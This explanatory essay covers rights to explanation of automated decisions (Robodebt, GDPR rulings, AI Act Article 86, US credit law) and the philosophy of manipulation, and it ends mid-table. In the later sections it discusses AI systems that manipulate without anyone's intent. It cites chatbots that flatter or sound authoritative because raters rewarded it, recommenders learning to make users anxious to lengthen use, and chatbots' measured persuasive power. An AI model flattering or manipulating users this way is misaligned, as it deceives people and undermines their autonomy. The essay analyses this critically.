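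The government abandoned the practice in November 2019, when it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had claimed about 1.7 billion dollars from more than 400,000 people and collected over 700 million. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is strong evidence that an explainable rule is not enough for accountability. It is weaker evidence about what clear explanations to individuals can achieve, because many people received letters that did not clearly explain the calculation. Some of them paid debts they might have disputed if they had understood how the amounts were calculated.

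The information that mattered most to the royal commission was outside the software. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the law. To judge the conduct of ministers and officials, the commission had to establish who had seen that advice and why the scheme had gone ahead. It could compel them to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a power that the people who received the debts did not have.

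## Legal rights to an explanation and what they deliver

Several laws give individuals a right to have an organisation explain a decision it made about them, though this right is weaker than a royal commission's power to demand answers. The most disputed of these rights is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

### What the GDPR requires

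Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or the person's agreement, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

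The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, but in neither article. The recital lists an explanation of the decision among the proper safeguards, and its example of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights by themselves.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the GDPR* (2017). They argued that Article 15 requires only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. Legislators had considered a binding right to an explanation of particular decisions but left it in a recital, which is not legally binding. Wachter and colleagues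 also warned that a company might avoid Article 22, which covers only fully automated decisions, by giving an employee a nominal part in the decision.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a model works in general can be so neatly separated from explaining a particular decision. Someone who knows exactly how a model works and what data it used about her can work out why she was refused, though this is much less true of a neural network than of a short formula.

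### Two credit scores in court

The EU Court of Justice settled most of this dispute in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

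The second case, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun and Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun and Bradstreet how it had reached this result. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun and Bradstreet to tell her, and a court later found that it had not told her enough, but the office responsible for enforcing that finding decided that it had met its obligation. She went to court again, and the Vienna court sent several questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them on 27 February 2025.

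The court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in the same year that they denied the right existed.

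Dun and Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law can't exclude access in advance for all trade secrets.

These rulings leave two large gaps. First, they apply only to decisions covered by Article 22, so a company whose employees really use their own judgement owes no explanation under this article. Second, a counterfactual tells people what would have changed the result but gives no reason for the rule behind it. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) reads the judgment more generously in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that an explanation should let people recognise possible breaches of the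 law, including the use of biased data or a failure to validate the system. The court did link the explanation to people's ability to contest decisions, but a counterfactual will rarely show how a company tested its model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can claim an explanation from the deployer of an AI system if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, education, public benefits and creditworthiness checks. Annex III also lists systems that run critical infrastructure, but the right does not apply to them.

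Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, whereas human involvement can defeat a claim under the GDPR. If a personnel manager rejects an applicant after looking at a software ranking, the applicant can ask what part the ranking played. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that the GDPR's right to explanation takes precedence wherever it applies. Article 86 would not help the man with the betting app, because Annex III does not include software that times gambling offers.

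It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026, because the article is in force but depends on a classification that does not apply yet. Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed neither the article nor that date. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the duties of the companies that make and use them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

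The better reading is that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the Article 86 right to an explanation does not apply to any system before then. A claimant could argue that Annex III already exists and that a system on it is therefore "listed", whatever the start date of the other rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the December 2027 date for the Annex III rules and does not mention Article 86.

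Some people may have to wait much longer. Under the omnibus, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a bank could keep using an older credit model without owing explanations under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

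One reason given in the omnibus for the delay is that companies lack technical standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

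People have already tried to use the right. In a Bulgarian case, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that its automatic billing fell under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025). The Bulgarian court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions. A second referral, published by EU Law Radar, asks whether a company satisfies Article 86 if an expert has used professional skill to check the software's result. The expert could confirm the result without knowing how the software reached it, so the check would justify the result without explaining it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged in May 2026 that neither case could succeed under Article 86, at least not yet.

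### Reasons without asking

Since the 1970s, Americans who are refused credit have had a right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't merely say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The same duty applies when a neural network makes the decision.

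| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions made by software alone, including scores that others draw on strongly | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system in Annex III | Refusals and other adverse credit decisions |
| Who must explain | The organisation that makes the automated decision | The deployer | The lender |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
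| Usable in December 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real one is missing. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. But the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

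The reasons American lenders give applicants can contain very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short or why it matters. To find the main reasons behind a score, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed.

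A lender could truthfully give different main reasons for the same decision, depending on which applicants it uses for comparison. When the bank in the invented credit case compared the woman with its average applicant, she lost the most points for missed payments. Suppose that applicants who narrowly pass have, on average, an income of 25,000 euros, 1.5 missed payments and five years at the same address. Compared with them, she loses 1.5 points for missed payments and 2 points for her years at the address, so length of residence becomes the main reason.

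Colorado tried to extend the duty beyond credit. A law passed in May 2024 would have required companies that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or insurance, to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, say how the AI contributed, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators postponed it in 2025. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027.

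### When the explainer is an opponent

Under all these laws, the organisation that made the decision also explains it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this undermines post-hoc explanations. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has a reason to prefer the explanation that makes the bank look best.

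The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data, and Bordt and colleagues show in experiments that these choices lead to different explanations of the same decision. There is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with, so the bank can choose among them without lying. The applicant sees only the explanation the bank selected and can't check it without access to the model. Someone who has that access can test the model for discrimination directly and hardly needs the bank's explanation.

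Some explanations are useful despite this argument, because a regulator can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model. But the bank can still choose which true statement to send. A law could limit that choice by fixing the comparison group in advance or by requiring several counterfactuals, though the Court of Justice has not required either.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is also a reason to give outsiders direct access. Under the trade secrets rule in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, the court or data protection authority can see, case by case, the information a company wants to withhold. The digital omnibus goes further for systems supervised by the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain the system, and keep data and documents. It can also appoint independent auditors, inspect premises and question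 staff. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

These powers would seldom apply to the bank. The AI Office mainly supervises systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other deployers. The omnibus also lets equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents they need for their work through those national authorities.

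Inspectors depend on records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although for Annex III systems these duties also do not apply until December 2027. Six months is short for a discrimination claim, since an applicant may not suspect anything until she learns how others fared. Logs of individual decisions also reveal little about why a company chose its data or target variable, so Selbst and Barocas wanted companies to document those choices during development.

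A duty to arrange an audit can also fail if companies decide whether the duty applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law gives employers wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their tools.

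### Who uses these rights, and what they get

There is little evidence on how often people invoke these rights. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 41% of people in the EU had heard of their right to have a say when decisions are automated, and far fewer had used it. People who do ask often get poor answers. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022), volunteers asked 26 insurers in five European countries how they had set the volunteers' premiums. The replies varied widely, and many left out requested information. The study predates *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, which now gives such customers a stronger case if software alone set their premium.

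Determined claimants can win more, usually with help, but few people could keep up a long legal fight over one decision. Uber drivers, backed by a union and a data-rights group, used GDPR requests to ask why the company had closed their accounts over alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that software had made most of these decisions with little more than symbolic human involvement, and ordered Uber to explain them. Later that year a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties because it had still not fully complied with its duties to explain.

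In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. These could include a driver's request for evidence in an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), but must still reach a deal with the European Parliament before the proposal can become law.

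The benefit of an explanation is easiest to see when a decision rests on a factual mistake. An American who is refused credit because of a credit report can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, about 1,000 people checked their reports. One in five got a credit agency to correct something, and for about one in twenty the correction was large enough that they might be offered cheaper credit. Researchers had recruited these people and coached them through the process, so the study shows how many errors a careful check can find but is weak evidence of how many people check carefully after being refused credit.

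Legal pressure can also change the model itself, which helps even people who never ask for an explanation. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on 12 criteria, including how long a person has lived at their current address, with points that people can look up and add up themselves. The 2023 ruling was not the only pressure on the agency, which had already faced years of public criticism. But an agency that must explain its scores to anyone who asks has a good reason to prefer a model it can explain.

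## What manipulation is and whether an AI system can do it

Rights to an explanation help people who want to challenge a decision, but the man with the betting app has none to challenge. If he has a complaint, it is that the company manipulated him by offering a free bet twenty minutes after he lost. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what counts as manipulation, and on whether software can manipulate him when nobody told it to exploit his losses.

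### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later. She can persuade them by arguing that customers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts should earn more commission. She can also offer overtime pay, which they are free to turn down. If she threatens to sack them, she coerces them by leaving them only one acceptable option, but they still understand their situation and decide how to respond. If she is bluffing and has no power to sack anyone, she manipulates them, because they base their decision on a false belief she planted.

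Some influences that are neither persuasion nor coercion are not manipulation either. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets work through fear and disgust and give most smokers no new information, but few people would call them manipulative. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* makes a similar point about an AI mental health assistant that influences its patients by appealing to social stereotypes. Even if the assistant neither persuades nor coerces them, it does not follow that it manipulates them.

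Nudges, which steer people without removing any options or significantly changing their costs, are the most disputed cases. For example, patients may be more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if he says that 10% die. Defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other, so he can hardly be manipulating patients by choosing deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counters that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for the interview.

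The entry also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong, though the answers constrain each other. If manipulation included every influence except persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then the warning photographs on cigarette packets would be wrong. Anyone who defines manipulation this broadly therefore has to accept that some of it is permissible.

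### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover, usually by exploiting a weakness. Their best example is a man who plans to spend the evening drinking martinis, although he thinks he shouldn't. His friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He decides not to drink. The articles were accurate and he made the choice he thought best, but if he learned of the plan, he would feel that his friends had made the choice for him.

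The usual counterexample is an open guilt trip, described by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, but her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Many people would call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues disagree. They argue that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she acted on a bad reason. This reply preserves their definition, but it stretches the meaning of coercion to include a father's complaints when his daughter can't resist them.

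In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. On this account, if a customer notices that a car salesman is playing on his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him, even though he did exactly what he does to customers who don't notice. Klenk fears that governments will therefore educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can answer much of this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. A regulator could condemn the salesman's practice without asking what each customer noticed.

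On a second account, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason. The example that fits best is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes past too quickly to notice and makes viewers want a drink. Most manipulation isn't like this. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter article by Susser and colleagues, describes someone who gets their partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. The partner's reasoning works perfectly well, but it starts from a false belief.

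The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a wider definition, in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. Someone then has to decide how much engagement is sufficient. Sunstein accepts that it can be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if the trick was justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's capacity to reflect as much as it needed to, so it wasn't manipulation on Sunstein's definition.

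Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996. In his view, people ideally believe what is true, want what they have reason to want, and feel emotions that suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. Its single definition of manipulation covers lies, temptation and incitement.

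The man who gave up his martinis is a counterexample to Noggle's account, because his friends moved him towards a better decision. Another is Mike, who sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty. By his own standards he is not leading her astray, so on Noggle's account he doesn't manipulate her, but a cynical father who said the same words would be manipulating her. Barnhill's solution is to judge by what is actually in the target's interest, not by what the manipulator believes.

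Klenk's account is the broadest. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do, think or feel it. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and a manipulator may plan with great care.

His best example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. The advertisers hide nothing from her and don't care whether she has any reason to want a child.

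The problem with Klenk's definition is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and suspects that this is usually permissible. A man who tells a joke to cheer up a sad friend is also manipulating him under this definition, because he doesn't care whether the joke gives the friend a reason to feel better. Most people who complain of manipulation mean it as an accusation, but Klenk doesn't use the word that way.

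### The same cases under each account

Four more cases, added to Mike's guilt trip, show how far the accounts disagree:

- A nurse dims the light over a patient who is awake during a small operation. He becomes calmer without noticing why, although she made no attempt to hide what she did.
- A government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Registrations rise because few people bother to change the default.
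- An advertiser reaches a teenager when software has detected that she feels worthless.
- A chatbot flatters its users because people gave flattering answers higher ratings during its training.

The third case resembles a real controversy. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

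| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | No | Only if guilt is not a reason | Only if Mike thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| Nurse's unnoticed help | No, because she isn't hiding it | Yes | No | Yes, if read literally |
| Organ donor default | Only if people can't easily notice it | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
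| Advertisement timed to a low mood | Yes | Yes, on the wider version | Yes, if the advertiser thinks she has no good reason to buy | Yes |
| Flattering chatbot | Only if someone meant to hide it | Yes, on the wider version | Only if someone meant to mislead | Yes, if training gives it an aim |

Klenk's definition of manipulation can cover a nurse, even though he mentions a nurse in a footnote as someone whose unnoticed influence is plainly not manipulative. She meets the definition if she wanted to calm the patient and would have dimmed the light whether or not doing so showed him a reason to be calm.

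The timed advertisement comes closest to manipulation on every account, and Susser and colleagues call such a practice manipulative "beyond any doubt". The late-night free bet resembles it closely, so the man with the app can complain without settling the philosophical dispute first. Barnhill doubts that settling it is the most useful thing philosophers can do. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she thinks it is better to ask what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and whether they are right to worry.

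The chatbot is harder to judge, because three of the four verdicts depend on whether someone, or something, had an aim.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, illustrates the problem with an invented social network called Sharely. One evening it shows Alice photographs of her friends at parties, which make her unhappy about staying at home. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Sharely's software has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. In a second version, her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is in the same mood. He may have the same effect on her, but he isn't manipulating her, because he knows nothing about her mood.

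The comparison suggests that manipulation requires an intention, and Noggle and Susser et al. both say that it does. But it is hard to say who or what at Sharely had one. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything, and Sharely's carefully worded public statements are poor evidence of what it intends. Perhaps no employee foresaw the effect on people like Alice. The claim that the software itself has intentions is also controversial.

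One answer is that the aim belongs to the deployer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can derive an intention to manipulate from its designer's intention, and that the law could also use foreseeable harm as a test, as it does in negligence. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. The betting company fits this description because it wants more bets and lets software find ways to get them. If its engineers then notice that offers cluster after losses and leave the system running, they can no longer claim ignorance.

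This answer works less well when nobody could have foreseen what the software would learn. One chapter of the book edited by Jongepier and Klenk describes manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as emergent, meaning it can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for the aim in how the system works. They discuss four features that a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path to the reward runs through the user's state of mind:

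post shown today → user's mood tomorrow → time spent tomorrow

Suppose a recommender can show a man one of two posts. An interesting article would hold his attention for 5 minutes tonight and leave his mood unchanged, and he would spend another 5 minutes on the app tomorrow. An alarming post would hold him for only 4 minutes tonight, but it would make him anxious, and he would scroll for 10 minutes tomorrow. A system that maximises tonight's minutes picks the article, but one that maximises the total over both days picks the alarming post, by 14 minutes to 10, even though nobody told it to make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues note the irony that platforms became interested in rewarding long-term use partly because they wanted less clickbait.

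An incentive to manipulate doesn't by itself make a system manipulative, because the system may never learn to act on it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test is to change the behaviour's consequences. If anxious users started leaving the app and the system then learned to stop alarming them, that would be evidence that it had been alarming them to keep them scrolling.

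On this approach, the flattering chatbot could manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. Training on human approval gives a model an incentive to win approval by whatever means work. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because that tone persuaded the people rating their answers. They stress that designers remain responsible, whatever the system's intent.

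Researchers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. They have no agreed way to measure intent, and deciding which influences are harmful requires value judgements. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what its students believe. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends using incentives, intent and covertness to identify the "purposefully" manipulative techniques that the Act prohibits. But it warns that covertness is an imperfect guide, because some forms of manipulation, such as guilt trips, are often open.

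Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose a simpler test, which Graff discusses. A behaviour that influences someone can be manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, whereas Sharely showed her those photographs because they get people like her to click. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly replaces intentional influence with "non-accidental" influence to include recommenders and generative AI.

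Graff objects that we often can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This is true, but the test doesn't require that much detail. Sharely knows that it rewarded clicks, and it could run an experiment to find out whether party photographs increase them.

Graff's solution is to stop asking whether the influence is manipulation. On his view, online influence that predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. A housing company that lets a building collapse on its tenants is at fault whatever it intended.

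Graff gives two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act on good reasons, and their choices must fit their broader commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead would hardly matter, but if Sharely exploits her insecurity whenever she logs in, she may end up living by reasons that aren't her own. Critics reply that accidental influences make people act irrationally all the time. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that software that targets individual weaknesses reduces it more than everyday life does.

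This view makes it easier to hold a company responsible when nobody can prove what it intended. But Graff does not say how much risk is too much, and he admits that he offers warning signs instead of clear criteria.

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that looking only at individuals misses most of what is wrong with manipulation. They describe "stochastic manipulation", in which each message has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a significant effect on a group. If a message changes one vote in 200 and reaches two million voters, it changes 10,000 votes, but nobody can tell which ones. Benn and Lazar argue that this does not gravely wrong the individual voters, because each had only a small chance of being swayed. The more serious wrong is that a few companies have this power over whole populations, and outsiders can't find out how well it works.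 Asking platforms to fix this by controlling what people see may make matters worse, because it gives them more power, and Benn and Lazar don't want governments to have that power either.

They explain why accountability matters even when each effect is tiny, but they underestimate what many messages can do to one person. If each late-night offer has an independent 5% chance of getting the man to place a bet he would not otherwise have made, then after 100 offers the probability that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. He can expect to have placed about five extra bets. If he has a gambling problem, he has a serious complaint of his own.

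### Why manipulation is wrong

The most common view is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues argue that people who are covertly influenced can't deliberate properly, because they don't know what is affecting them, and may make choices they can't endorse as their own. This is why the calorie articles wronged the man who gave up his martinis, even though he benefited. Benefits can sometimes outweigh the wrong. For example, Susser and colleagues think it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to place healthy food at eye level, but accept that the benefit may justify it.

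A second view is that manipulation is wrong because it leaves people worse off. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that companies' power to influence customers is alarming when the two have different interests. A customer may buy something she doesn't need or pay too much. A regulator can measure these losses more easily than lost autonomy, but on this view the man with the martinis has no grounds for complaint.

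On a third view, manipulation is wrong when it exploits people. Benn and Lazar define exploitation as using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to accept terms they would never have accepted if the two sides were more equal. They apply this to the exchange of personal data for free online services. They doubt that companies exploit individual users, because one person's data is worth almost nothing, but think users as a group have a much stronger complaint. The definition also fits the free bet, since the company knows how losing affects its customers and uses that knowledge to get them to bet again.

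Suppose the man wins 500 euros with his free bet and never gambles again. He is better off, so on the welfare view the result is not harmful, although the practice can still be wrong because it costs most customers money. On the autonomy view the offer was still wrong, and on the exploitation view the company still tried to profit from his weakness. The health service that learns when patients forget their tablets does well on both the welfare and exploitation views. On the autonomy view it should also make sure that patients know why the reminder arrives when it does.

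### Whether ordinary advertising does the same

Sceptics reply that advertisers have always exploited people's weaknesses. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people assailed by demons that gave them a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp later held that uninformative advertising can be manipulative, while Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom is. Michael Phillips accepted that some advertising manipulates people but used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power.

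The sceptics are right that much targeted advertising resembles older advertising. Sports magazines have long shown running shoe adverts to people who read about running, and Benn and Lazar agree that most online targeting is of this kind. But the comparison can also count against ordinary advertising, since an old practice may be manipulative too.

It also overlooks differences between the billboard and the betting app. The billboard appeals to weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, whereas the app responds to one man's habits and targets him when he is weakest. Because everyone sees the same billboard, a journalist or regulator can judge it by asking how a reasonable person would react. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that this test fails when a company aims a message at one person at one moment of the day. The company may produce so many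 versions that it can't monitor them all, or retrieve a particular one if a court asks for it.

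## How profiling and persuasive systems influence people, and how strongly

A company that sends different messages to thousands of people can learn which ones work without knowing why. The betting company needs no theory about what losing does to people. It needs records of who bet again after which offer, and software that repeats five steps:

1. Collect data. The app records every bet, win, loss and login.
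2. Infer. A model trained on other customers' records estimates how likely this man is to bet again tonight, and how each possible offer would change that.
3. Choose or write a message, and pick a time to send it.
4. Measure whether he bets.
5. Adjust the model to fit the result, and start again.

Suppose a betting company's customer has just lost, and there is a 10% chance that he will bet more of his own money before morning if he hears nothing. A message about tomorrow's match raises the chance to 12%, and a free bet that expires at midnight raises it to 18%. The free bet's effect is 8 percentage points, because he had a 10% chance of betting anyway. The company can measure that effect only by sending nothing to a random group of similar customers. From then on, its software mostly sends the free bet but occasionally tries something else in case it works better. The data look the same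 whether a customer accepts because the offer is good value or because he is desperate to win back his losses.

### Cambridge Analytica and personality-matched advertisements

The best-known attempt to profile voters, by the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, relied on personality. The company claimed to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and to predict their personalities well enough to match political advertisements to them. Some of its data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher whose quiz app collected data on a few hundred thousand Facebook users and their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data collection affected up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump, and closed in 2018 after a former employee described its methods to journalists.

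Official inquiries confirmed that Cambridge Analytica had misused data, but not that its methods were powerful. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users about what its app collected. The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company's claim to hold 5,000 pieces of data per person looked exaggerated, that most of its methods were standard, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. Some of the company's staff had doubted the predictions. Neither inquiry measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, so the affair is very weak evidence about persuasion.

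Sandra Matz and colleagues offered better evidence in 2017, from three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They selected audiences who had "liked" pages popular with extraverts or with introverts. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, one advertisement showed a woman dancing in a crowd and another a quieter scene. People shown the advertisement that matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy. But only 390 of the 3.1 million people that campaign reached bought anything, or about one in 8,000.

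Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that this was not a properly randomised experiment. Facebook's software selected who within each audience would see an advertisement, favouring people it predicted would respond. If it showed the matched advertisements to people who were already more likely to buy, those advertisements would have sold more even if the matching had no effect. The campaigns also appealed to people's tastes, so they were closer to ordinary advertising than to manipulation, although a company could use the same technique to find people who are anxious or lonely.

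### What conversation adds

An advertisement can't answer objections, but a chatbot can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation moved them 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

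| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

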